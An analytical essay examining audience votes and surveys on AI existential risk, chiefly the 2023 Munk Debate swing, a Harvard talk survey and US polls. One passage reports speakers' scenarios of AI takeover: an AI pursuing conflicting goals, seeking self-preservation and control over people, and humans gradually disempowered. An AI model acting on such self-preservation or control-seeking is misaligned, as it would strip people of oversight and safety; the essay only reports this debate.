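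In *Winning on the Merits* (2017), Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues tried to separate the strength of an argument from the way a debater delivers it. They used software to divide each of 118 debates from the same series into topics, about 14 per debate on average. Their model treated each topic as either strong or weak for each side. They did not label the strengths in advance. The model learned which combinations of topic strength and language were associated with winning, then used the language of a new debate to infer the strength of its topics and predict the result.

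The model predicted the winner correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when it used language alone and 58.5 percent for a model based only on applause and laughter. It classed 59.5 percent of the winners' topics as strong, against 54.5 percent of the losers'. When winners changed the subject, they moved to a topic that was strong for them 61 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for losers.

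This result may be circular, because the model learned what "strong" meant partly from which side won. Wang and colleagues checked this by asking three people to judge topics from 20 debates without knowing the results. Of the topics that made sense to them, the judges rated 44 percent as strong for the winners and 30 percent as strong for the losers. The judges often disagreed, but all three found more strong topics on the winning side. This is fairly good evidence that the content of an argument affects the swing.

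Both studies describe what winners tended to do, which doesn't prove that doing it caused them to win. A team with a better case may find it easier to take up its opponents' points. Neither study lists the opening vote among its predictors, although ceilings and drift should both help whichever side starts behind. A useful comparison would be a model that always predicts that the side starting behind will win, regardless of what the debaters say.

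### Votes at other AI debates

Published results from other AI debates are often incomplete. Kahn (2019), in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*, reports that a sold-out audience of 300 voted 52.1 percent against the claim that AI will do more harm than good. If everyone voted, about 12 votes separated the sides. Project Debater opened the case for each team, and human speakers, including Natarajan, continued it. Without an opening vote for comparison, the result can't show whether the debate changed anyone's mind.

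The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco* describes an event for 900 people on whether truth will survive AI. Lanier again took the sceptical side, with the author Nicholas Carr, against the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI company Perplexity. At the start, 68 percent of the audience was optimistic. The sceptics won after persuading 23 percent of the audience to switch. If all the switchers were optimists and nobody moved the other way, 45 percent of the audience was optimistic at the end. But if 6 percent moved towards optimism, the optimists lost the debate while keeping a 51 percent majority.

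Sylvans' *Artificial intelligence debate June 2023* (2023) reports that members of a debating club carried a motion that AI will bring benefits, but not how far opinion shifted during the debate. A debate at University College London dealt more directly with existential risk. The organiser's post, *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate*, reports that 60 to 70 people attended and that about two-thirds raised their hands when a participant asked who thought AI was an existential risk. The organiser gave that figure from memory, and people answered in front of their friends. The organiser also guessed that fewer than a quarter had previously engaged with AI safety, so most of those who raised their hands probably didn't already believe AI was an existential risk.

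| Debate | Motion or question | First vote | Final vote or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Squared US, 2016 | Don't trust the promise of AI | 30% for, 41% against, 29% undecided | 59% for, 30% against, 11% undecided; motion's supporters won |
| Cambridge Union, 2019 | AI will do more harm than good | None reported | 52.1% against |
| Sylvans, 2023 | AI will bring benefits | None reported | Motion carried |
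| The Free Press, San Francisco | Will truth survive AI? | 68% optimistic | 23% switched to the sceptics, who won |
| University College London | Is AI an existential risk? | Show of hands during the debate, about two-thirds yes | None reported |

In both debates with a reported opening vote, the more optimistic side started ahead and lost. The sceptics may have had better arguments, but random changes of vote would also tend to favour the side that started behind. Lanier was on the winning team both times, which may also have affected the results. Neither audience voted on whether AI could cause human extinction.

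Small changes in the question can also produce quite different answers from the same people. At a 2018 debate on AI ethics in Bath, the organisers gave the audience anonymous clickers and hid the results until voting closed, so that people couldn't follow the majority. In *Outcome of grand debate on AI ethics*, Bryson (2018), one of the speakers, described the audience as largely optimistic about technology. Yet more of them thought AI was incompatible with democracy than thought it was bad for society.

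## What did the votes at the 2023 Munk Debate on AI show?

The audience at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall voted on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before and after the debate on 22 June 2023, but the second vote went badly wrong. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes the event as sold out. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

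Bengio and LeCun, who argued on opposite sides, had shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on the technology they were debating. An audience member who wanted to defer to an expert could therefore have chosen either side.

Support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 percent, and the organisers recorded a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The organisers published the percentages but not the number of voters, which makes a change this small hard to interpret.

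### What the four speakers argued

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed each speaker shortly before the debate, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts.

Tegmark described three ways AI could lead to disaster. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people have wiped out species while clearing rainforest for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might order an obedient superintelligence to do it. Or companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that don't, until humans are neither in control nor needed.

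Bengio argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, and therefore to control its surroundings, including people. Recent chatbots had convinced him that superhuman AI could be close, but he said he would worry even if it were 20 years away, because preparing would take a long time.

LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and compared it to making jet engines reliable. He said engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than humans, test them, and improve them gradually. He argued that these machines would have no drive to dominate anyone, since humans got theirs from evolving in hierarchical groups. He also said that nobody would build the machines if they couldn't be made safe.

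Mitchell said current systems have no desires or agency of their own. She thought only misuse by bad actors could plausibly lead to catastrophe, but she doubted that AI would give them a uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity, because society has many layers of protection. She also thought talk of extinction could deprive people of some of AI's benefits.

### Applause on a timer

According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-generated summary of the recording, Griffiths asked the audience to applaud when a speaker's countdown clock reached zero. The clock ran for each of the four speakers' opening statements, rebuttals and closing statements, so it set the timing of up to 12 rounds of applause.

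The summary's time stamps suggest that the speaker changed at roughly 42, 45 and 48 minutes, during the three-minute rebuttals, so some of this applause should fall at those points. Applause at a change of speaker doesn't count as support for what the previous speaker had just said.

The summary doesn't mention laughter, but it condenses what the speakers said and doesn't describe the sound of the room, so people may well have laughed. One place to check for it is the end, when the voting system had failed and Griffiths apparently suggested that a visual AI could judge the show of hands. Any laughter at that point was probably about technology failing during a debate on whether it might take over.

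### From 67 percent to 64 percent

Before the opening statements, audience members voted by scanning a code with their phones. Griffiths warned them not to use the hall's Wi-Fi because it might be overloaded. The result was 67 percent for the motion and 33 percent against. When asked whether they might change their minds during the debate, 92 percent answered yes. The trouble with the count came at the end of the debate.

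After the closing statements, Griffiths reminded everyone of the 67 percent and invited them to vote again. When the voting system didn't work, he asked supporters of the motion to raise their hands. He then said that people who had bought tickets would receive a ballot by email within 24 hours, and that the debate was a draw for now.

In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt counted the raised hands of the people visible on camera behind the stage and found them almost evenly split. He also inferred from the moderator's remarks that Griffiths couldn't see a clear majority in the rest of the hall.

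A near-tie among so few people is weak evidence about the whole audience. If the camera showed 30 people and 64 percent of the hall supported the motion, a random group of that size would have about 19 raised hands on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. Fifteen hands would be low but not extraordinary. People who sit together also often arrive together and share opinions, which makes lopsided groups more common. Some supporters may not have raised their hands, particularly if they were still trying to vote on their phones.

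The first figures to circulate for the second vote were 61 percent for and 39 percent against. Von Wendt saw them at the end of the video and wrote his post within days of the debate. A reader later pointed out that the organisers had updated their page to 64 percent and 36 percent.

It isn't clear where the 61 percent came from. If it was a partial count of the emailed ballots, later replies must have been more favourable to the motion. For example, if half the ballots had arrived by then, the other half would have had to be 67 percent in favour, the same as the opening vote, to bring the total to 64. That would suggest the result depended on who replied and how quickly. But the 61 percent could also have been a mistake, or have included votes from the broken system.

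### Why some reports say 3 points and others 4

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of minus 3 percent and names the con team, LeCun and Mitchell, as the winners. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the week after the debate, reports a 4 percent gain for the same team. The reader who reported the updated result also put the gain at 4 percent and suggested that rounding explained the difference.

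Rounding can produce a 4-point change between results published as 67 and 64 percent. For example, if support fell from 67.4 to 63.6 percent, the exact change would be 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, but the rounded percentages would be 3 points apart. Results published as 67 and 64 could be anywhere from about 2 to about 4 points apart. If every combination of decimals were equally likely, the exact change would round to 3 in six cases out of eight, to 2 in one, and to 4 in one.

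The organisers could settle this by publishing the number of votes for each side, which would also show whether the change was large enough to take seriously.

### Could the change be chance?

Suppose 1,000 people voted each time, and each group was an independent random sample from the same large population. The two results would usually differ a little even if opinion in that population stayed the same.

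The estimated standard error of the change between the two votes is 2.1 percentage points. The variance for each vote is the share for the motion times the share against it, divided by the number of voters. That is 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.00022, for the first vote and 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.00023, for the second. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 0.021.

A 3-point change is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about 16 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A 3-point change would meet that standard with about 1,900 voters in each round. If 1,000 people voted at first and only 300 replied to the email, the change would be less than one standard error. The earlier result of 61 percent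 would have been more convincing, since a 6-point fall with 1,000 voters in each round is about 2.8 standard errors.

This calculation is probably too unfavorable to LeCun and Mitchell, however, because many of the same people must have voted in both polls. If the polls were independent samples, randomly chosen voters from each would disagree with each other about 45 percent of the time. Such a large share of an audience rarely changes its answer in one evening.

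If the same 1,000 people voted both times, the standard error of the change depends on how many of them switched. Suppose 40 moved against the motion and 10 moved towards it. Support falls by 30 people, or 3 points, and the standard error is the square root of the 50 people who switched, or about 7 people. The change is more than four standard errors, so random wavering would be a poor explanation. If 240 moved against the motion and 210 moved towards it, support would again fall by 30 people, but the standard error would be about 21 people, making the change about 1.4 standard errors.

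The published percentages fit both cases, and matching each person's first vote with their second may be impossible if the first vote was anonymous.

### Who answered the email?

A large number of voters would reduce the effect of chance but wouldn't help if supporters and opponents replied at different rates. Such nonresponse bias could have produced the entire swing without anyone changing their mind.

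In a hypothetical audience of 1,000, 670 people support the motion, 330 oppose it, and nobody changes their mind during the debate. If 35 percent of the supporters and 40 percent of the opponents reply to the email, about 235 people vote for the motion and 132 vote against it. Support among the 367 voters is then 64 percent, the same as the published result.

Only the ratio between the two response rates matters. Supporters here are seven-eighths as likely to reply as opponents, and rates of 70 and 80 percent, or 7 and 8 percent, would give the same result. A higher overall response rate therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate result, although it limits how different the two rates can be. If everyone replied, there would be no nonresponse bias.

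The same bias could also have hidden a much larger change or a change in the opposite direction. Each row below ends with the published 64 percent.

| True support after the debate | Supporters who reply | Opponents who reply | Support in the emailed vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32% | 42% | 64% |
| 67% | 35% | 40% | 64% |
| 64% | 38% | 38% | 64% |
| 60% | 40% | 34% | 64% |
| 50% | 53% | 30% | 64% |

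In the first row, Bengio and Tegmark gained three points in the hall, but the published result shows them losing three. In the last row, they lost 17 points in the hall, and the published result does not show most of that loss.

Either kind of bias is plausible. People who changed their minds may have been keener to record it, especially if they knew that the size of the swing decides the winner. Supporters of the motion may have thought their votes weren't needed, since they had seen that they were in a clear majority. On the other hand, people who went home frightened about extinction might have been more likely to open the email than those who had decided there was nothing to worry about.

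The emailed ballot may also have missed some of the audience. According to Video Highlight, Griffiths promised it to attendees who had bought tickets. If one person had bought four tickets, the three guests may have voted at the start but received no ballot. Unlike nonrespondents, they would have had no chance to reply. The delay gave recipients time to discuss the debate with friends, or read about it, before answering. Voters could also have misreported their opinions strategically, as in any debate decided by the swing.

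A difference in reply rates could explain a 3-point change if opponents were only about 14 percent more likely to reply than supporters, and a gap that small could easily arise by accident. For true support to have been 50 percent, supporters had to be nearly 1.8 times as likely to reply as opponents, which is possible but would need a stronger reason.

### Did the sceptics win?

LeCun and Mitchell won under the usual swing rule, and both Munk Debates and Global Nerdy reported them as the winners. Global Nerdy also noted that a clear majority of the audience believed AI was an existential threat.

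On 28 June, Munk Debates promoted an article in The Hub whose headline emphasised the majority view that AI poses an existential threat, while noting that the debate had persuaded a few people otherwise. In their own summary, the organisers wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions.

That last claim is unsupported because the net change doesn't show how many people switched. If the same people voted both times, as many as 69 percent could have switched. In an audience of 100, that would mean all 33 opponents became supporters and 36 of the 67 supporters became opponents. That is implausible, but a switch by 10 or 20 percent of the audience would be unremarkable and would fit the totals just as well.

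Ninety-two percent of the audience said they might change their minds. According to von Wendt, Griffiths called the figure extraordinary and possibly a record for the series. One of von Wendt's readers noted that most of those people apparently hadn't changed their minds, which could also be taken as a sign that the debate failed to persuade them.

But saying you might change your mind is easy, and refusing to consider it at a public debate sounds closed-minded. Someone who saw a 5 percent chance of switching could truthfully answer yes. If all of the 92 percent who said yes thought like that, fewer than 5 in every 100 people would switch. The debate could also have changed how confident people were without changing their votes, as with a supporter who went from 90 to 60 percent sure.

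The majority for the motion is much better established than the swing. The first vote, when the system worked, was about two to one in favor, and both published versions of the second vote also showed a majority in favor. The main evidence against this majority is the near-tie behind the stage, which comes from a small group. So most of the audience probably still supported the motion at the end. Bengio and Tegmark probably didn't gain much support, but it is uncertain whether they lost any.

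### What did a vote for the motion mean?

A majority for the motion doesn't mean that most of the audience expected a catastrophe. In his interview with Mitchell, published by The Hub, Griffiths said the organisers had deliberately set a high bar by asking about existential risk. Tegmark set a much lower one on stage. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary on the debate, quotes him: "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." LeCun called the risk "negligible".

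Those two statements are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million agrees with both men and could vote either way. Tegmark's definition would also make the motion almost impossible to oppose, since even Mitchell declined to predict what AI would be like in 500 years.

Griffiths introduced a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom after the rebuttals, when the audience had already cast its first vote. The definition covers both extinction and permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential. Someone who had been thinking only of extinction might therefore have accepted the broader definition and moved towards the motion without becoming more worried. If many people did, the debate must have moved others against the motion for total support to fall.

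The motion also set no time period. Mitchell argued mainly about the foreseeable future, and Bengio spoke of years or decades. One AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark complained afterwards that this made much of the discussion irrelevant. If astronomers predicted that a giant meteor would hit the Earth in 2123, he wrote, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. So a voter convinced by Mitchell that dangerous AI is a century away could still have supported the motion.

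The same researcher thought LeCun and his opponents disagreed partly about whether to count efforts to prevent the danger when judging how serious it is. In his comparison, a city resident and a fire chief can agree about how often cities burn. The resident might still say that spreading fires aren't much of a threat, because fire departments and building codes stop them, while the chief, whose job is to stop them, has to treat the threat as extremely serious.

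LeCun was in a similar position to the resident, because he thought engineers would make AI safe. Bengio replied on stage that proposing solutions to the safety problem meant accepting that "there is a problem that needs to be fixed." Someone convinced by LeCun's plan could have voted against the motion because the plan would work, or for it because the plan was necessary. In his interview with Griffiths, LeCun said that scaled-up versions of the chatbots of 2023 would be "intrinsically unsafe" if they reached human-level intelligence, though he didn't think scaling alone would get them there.

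Careful viewers also confused the probability of building superhuman AI with the probability that it would be catastrophic. In a table of the speakers' positions, von Wendt first listed Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. A commenter, evidently Bengio, corrected him, saying that the figure was the probability of building superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

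If an attentive viewer watching the recording could mix up these two probabilities, some people in the hall probably did too. They may have voted for the motion because they expected AI to become more intelligent than humans, which LeCun also thought possible.

### Did tone or arguments move the vote?

Many viewers tried to explain the swing before anyone had shown that it wasn't random. Von Wendt, who strongly favoured Bengio and Tegmark, admitted that the difference could be random but then assumed that the two had been less convincing than he had hoped. He called his explanations highly speculative.

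Most of von Wendt's explanations were about how the speakers came across. Mitchell dismissed her opponents' fears as science fiction, which he thought might have made them seem deluded. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible but thought people would control it, so he could look like the reasonable person in the middle. Bengio and Tegmark agreed on nearly everything, and neither played that role. Von Wendt also thought their arguments were harder to follow than the familiar point that people have always been afraid of new technology.

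His readers drew different conclusions from the performances. Von Wendt thought Mitchell's manner had probably damaged her reputation, while one reader thought her confidence had improved it. Another found LeCun and Mitchell's arguments stronger and Tegmark's weak, but moved towards Bengio's position because the sceptics had only made points he already knew.

Others thought the worried side lacked evidence. In *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster argued that nobody on stage had made a credible, evidence-based case that existing AI posed an existential threat. They complained that the speakers said too little about what language models could and couldn't do. This could explain why some people turned against the motion. But Bengio had told Griffiths that he didn't think GPT-4, the most advanced chatbot model of the time, was dangerous by itself. His case was about what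 researchers might build next, so evidence about the limits of existing systems answers only part of it.

All these explanations could easily have been adapted to fit a different result. If support had risen to 70 percent, people could have credited Bengio's calm manner, Tegmark's vivid scenarios or a backlash against Mitchell's dismissiveness. To test the explanations, the organisers would have needed to ask voters which arguments convinced them and what they thought of each speaker, preferably before announcing a winner. Even then, people who had switched for other reasons might have named whichever argument they remembered best.

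A simpler explanation is that a large majority tends to shrink when people on both sides change their minds. If about 9 percent of each camp switched, support would fall from 67 to 64 percent. One of von Wendt's readers suggested that this might happen because people without strong opinions hear two pairs of equally impressive experts disagree, decide that the question is complicated and move towards fifty-fifty, whatever the experts say.

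The same reader wondered whether the opening 67 percent had much to do with AI. Before a debate on gene editing or nanotechnology, two-thirds of an audience might also have called it a threat, just because both sound new and powerful. The organisers could have checked by asking about another technology on the first ballot.

The more optimistic side started ahead and lost in the New York and San Francisco debates, while the more worried side did so in Toronto. These results don't suggest that hearing AI debated reliably makes audiences more or less afraid of it. The side that started ahead also lost IBM's preschool debate. If starting ahead made no difference to a team's chances, the leader would lose all four debates only one time in 16.

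## How closely do AI risk audiences match the wider public?

The Munk organisers did not publish the number of voters or how many people changed sides. Both figures are available for a much smaller event, a book talk by Nate Soares at the Harvard Science Center on 11 March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky.

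Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that about 180 people attended the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for another 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, such as the idea that language models might interpret human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Soares called for a halt to superintelligence but not to chatbots or self-driving cars. The survey had no question about that proposal.

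### What changed in the Harvard audience?

Attendees answered the same anonymous questions on their phones or computers before and after the event. There were 129 responses before and 113 after, and 89 people answered both times. Kestin and Soares based their main results on how those 89 people's answers changed, but they don't explain how they linked anonymous responses.

People first estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent, then rated their confidence in that answer. They also said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

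| Answers from the 89 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% range | 60–80% range |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the probability at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Very or completely confident | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

Kestin and Soares describe the median as rising from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the change look larger than it was. The median is the middle answer when all 89 are put in order. Because people chose ranges, the median can only stay the same or jump to another range, and one person crossing the 60 percent line could in principle have been enough to move it. The mean rose by only about 6 points. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

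People who knew less about the subject changed their views more. The survey after the event also asked how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
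| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The one remaining person, who had heard nothing at all, also moved up. Confidence also rose most among people with a little familiarity, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

The simplest explanation is that well-read people had already taken the arguments into account. But people rated their earlier knowledge only after the talk, and someone surprised by it might have decided afterward that they had known very little. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the objections. They may be right, but only two experts changed their answers.

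### How much can the Harvard survey show?

The survey had no control group of people who answered the questions twice without hearing the talk. Some people would probably have changed their answers anyway, especially if they were torn between two neighbouring ranges, but this should have lowered roughly as many answers as it raised. If each of the 35 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of 29 or more going up would have been about 1 in 17,000, so something about the event almost certainly raised people's answers.

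The arguments may not have caused the change in estimates. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a talk about the danger may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, although anonymity should have reduced that pressure. Others may have changed their estimates because they liked Soares. Everyone answered the second survey straight after the talk, so it can't show whether the new estimates lasted.

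Both authors had a stake in the result. Soares was the speaker and was promoting his book, and Harvard Square's *Nate Soares at the Harvard Science Center* advertised a signing afterwards. Kestin moderated. They disclose these roles and publish the full wording of their questions, but a similar result from researchers unconnected to the event would be more convincing.

The matched results also leave out half the audience. Some of the 40 people who answered only the first survey may have left early or been too unimpressed to answer the second. But even if nobody outside the matched group changed their mind, the 29 people who raised their estimates would be about 16 percent of the audience.

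Self-selection is a much bigger obstacle to generalising. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) was advertised with the claim that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction". Before Soares spoke, the 89 people's average estimate of the risk was about 50 percent. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in a 2023 survey, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave an average of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent.

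Before the talk, the estimates of people who barely knew the arguments did not differ significantly from those of people who had read a great deal about them. This suggests that the event attracted people who were already inclined to worry.

### The show of hands in London

The show of hands at University College London on 20 February 2024 is much weaker evidence. About two-thirds of the students called AI an existential risk, as Charlie Harrison, one of the organisers, recalled four weeks later in *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate*. With an audience of 65, misjudging the number of hands by six would change the result by nine percentage points.

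Harrison doesn't give the exact question, mention an opening vote, or say whether anyone then asked who disagreed. The people who kept their hands down could have been opposed, undecided or not listening.

It is also unclear which danger people had in mind. From conversations afterwards, Harrison thought the audience had found misuse most persuasive, particularly the use of AI to make biological weapons. A student worried about misuse could have raised a hand while dismissing the idea of an AI turning on humanity. UCL AI Society's *Debate* (2024), a 101-minute audio recording of the event, may show how the participant phrased the question, but not how many people raised their hands.

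The audience selected itself twice, first by signing up and then by turning up. The event page, *AI Safety Debate* (He and Harrison, 2024), lists 131 people as going, about twice as many as came. Harrison pointed out that the students weren't a representative sample, but he thought the result unsurprising because the public was also worried about existential risk. The show of hands can't establish that the two groups had similar views, though they may well have.

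### Who goes to these events?

Admission to TED's main conference started at $12,500 in 2025, according to Quillette's *Does TED Still Make Sense?* (2025). That was about double the price Herman gave in 2016. The writer, who had a free pass, met many entrepreneurs, investors and philanthropists. Some were regulars who wore special lapel pins, and some seemed to treat the talks as background to networking.

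People with high incomes tend to be more optimistic about AI. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April. Among those with family incomes of at least $100,000, 44 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 24 percent of those with less than $50,000. There was a similar gap between people with and without college degrees. A TED audience would therefore probably be more hopeful about AI than the public even before hearing a talk about it.

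On the other hand, the TED audience bought passes to a conference lasting several days, and Yudkowsky joined the programme too late for many of them to have come because of him. The Toronto audience bought tickets to a debate on one announced motion, and the Harvard audience chose a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Both were probably more interested in AI risk than the TED audience, though not necessarily more worried, since sceptics go to debates too.

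Price was less of a barrier at the universities. Tickets for the Harvard talk ranged from free to $31.88. Only 4 of the 89 people in the matched group were undergraduates, while 45 worked outside academia and 13 were retired. In a 2024 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. The 93 percent agreement recorded before Soares's talk is therefore a poor estimate of what Harvard students think.

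Concern about AI also varies with age. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 41 percent of American likely voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 and over. With enough information about an audience, a researcher could adjust for age, income and education. But that wouldn't correct for the interest that brought people to the event, because a retired engineer who goes to a lecture on extinction may think differently from one who stays at home.

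### What did surveys of the public find?

The share of Americans who seem worried about extinction from AI can be 16 percent or 73 percent, depending on the question. In its spring 2026 survey, YouGov asked about concern, while YouGov (2025) asked people to choose the most likely causes of human extinction. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll on how likely extinction is. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about a threat to human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

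| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025; 1,128 adult citizens | Which causes of human extinction are most likely? Choose up to three | 16% chose robots or AI |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 45% concerned, 38% not, 18% not sure |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? (paraphrased) | 27% said it was likely |
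| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? (paraphrased) | 73% concerned, 25% not |

These results are mostly compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could call it unlikely and still be very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad. That person would be counted in the 45 percent but not in the 27 percent. Someone who thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely to kill everyone would leave AI off a list of three, however dangerous they thought it was.

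The wording probably also explains part of the gap between 45 and 73 percent. It is easier to be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival than that it "will" end the human race, and almost everyone in the Quinnipiac poll gave an opinion. But that poll came about six months later, after a series of public warnings about AI agents, so some people may have become more worried.

Concern about extinction doesn't necessarily make AI a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two, while about 2 percent thought it was likely and did.

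People can also give answers that are hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) reported on an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults under a headline about most Americans expecting AI to destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is accurate, more than a tenth of the sample must have given both answers. Some of them may have been thinking of AI weapons, which wouldn't need to be smarter than people, and others may never have compared their two answers.

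News reports can change the wording further. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September 2026 that about two-thirds of people in a poll saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, described the result as fear. People can recognise a moderate risk without being afraid, as most drivers do.

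These surveys also have weaknesses. YouGov surveys people who volunteered for its panel, then weights their answers so that the sample resembles adult citizens in age, education, past votes and other respects. Its 2026 margin of error was plus or minus 3.8 points. But people who join a survey panel agree to answer questions on many topics, from beverages to elections, so there is less reason to expect unusual views about AI from them than from people who bought a ticket to hear about it.

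### How can the same public support and reject a ban?

Most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, and two polls found nearly the same share. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 percent in February, and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64 percent in a later AP-NORC poll. The polls differed more on how many people thought the pace was about right, with 19 percent in Pew's survey and 27 percent in AP-NORC's. Another 16 percent in Pew's survey weren't sure.

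Support for slowing down depends much more on the alternatives people are offered. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (October 2025) found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of development, only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. Many people who support a pause in a yes-or-no question may prefer a slowdown when that is an option.

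A two-way choice can produce an even larger majority. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which 8 in 10 favoured careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters who wanted both caution and a lead over China had to choose between them. The careful side would also have included people who wanted a few safety tests and others who wanted to shut the companies down.

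In the clearest example, the AI Policy Institute surveyed a single sample of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. The ban in these questions would have blocked AI more powerful than today's until research showed it was safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% for the ban | 17% for no regulation | 20% |
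| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% for the ban | 66% for standards | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% for standards | 8% for no regulation | 14% |

Voters supported a ban by more than three to one in one survey question and rejected it by the same ratio in another, so advocates and opponents of a ban could both cite the survey accurately. Most voters seem to prefer standards to a ban, and a ban to nothing. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29 percent supported the ban in one and rejected it in the other, without contradicting themselves.

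The same thing happened with local data centres. A ban on them, worded the same way each time, had 57 percent support when the alternative was a data centre with no rules specific to AI, but 38 percent when the alternative came with safety rules.

People voting on a debate motion also have to imagine the alternative for themselves. When Yudkowsky proposed his international ban, one TED listener might have compared it with tougher safety rules and another with doing nothing. If TED had taken a vote, those two could have voted differently even if they had the same opinions about AI.

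### Which comparisons are fair?

Comparing the same people's answers before and after an event is fair, and the Harvard survey does this well. Its result applies to the 89 people in the matched group, and perhaps to similar people at similar talks.

Comparing an audience with a national sample is also a fair way to see how unusual the audience was, if both answered the same question at about the same time. The Harvard question about global priorities nearly meets that condition. Before the talk, 93 percent of the matched group agreed with the statement, while 70 percent of 1,001 American voters had agreed with the same wording in July 2023.

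Kestin and Soares suggest that growing concern in the years between the surveys may explain some of this gap. YouGov's results make that less likely. In April 2023, 46 percent of the 20,810 adults it surveyed were concerned about AI ending the human race, and the figure was 45 percent three weeks after Soares's talk. Views about global priorities could have changed while concern about extinction didn't, but self-selection probably explains most of the gap.

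The two YouGov results also illustrate a third fair comparison, between national samples that answered the same question at different times. Views can change within parts of the population even when the total is stable. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals since 2023 but barely changed among conservatives.

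A change of opinion within an audience is almost no evidence of how worried a country is. Support for the motion at the Munk Debate fell from 67 to 64 percent, but that doesn't mean Canadians were becoming less worried, or that 64 percent of them thought AI was an existential threat. American polls can't establish what Canadians thought either, because they cover another country and use different questions.

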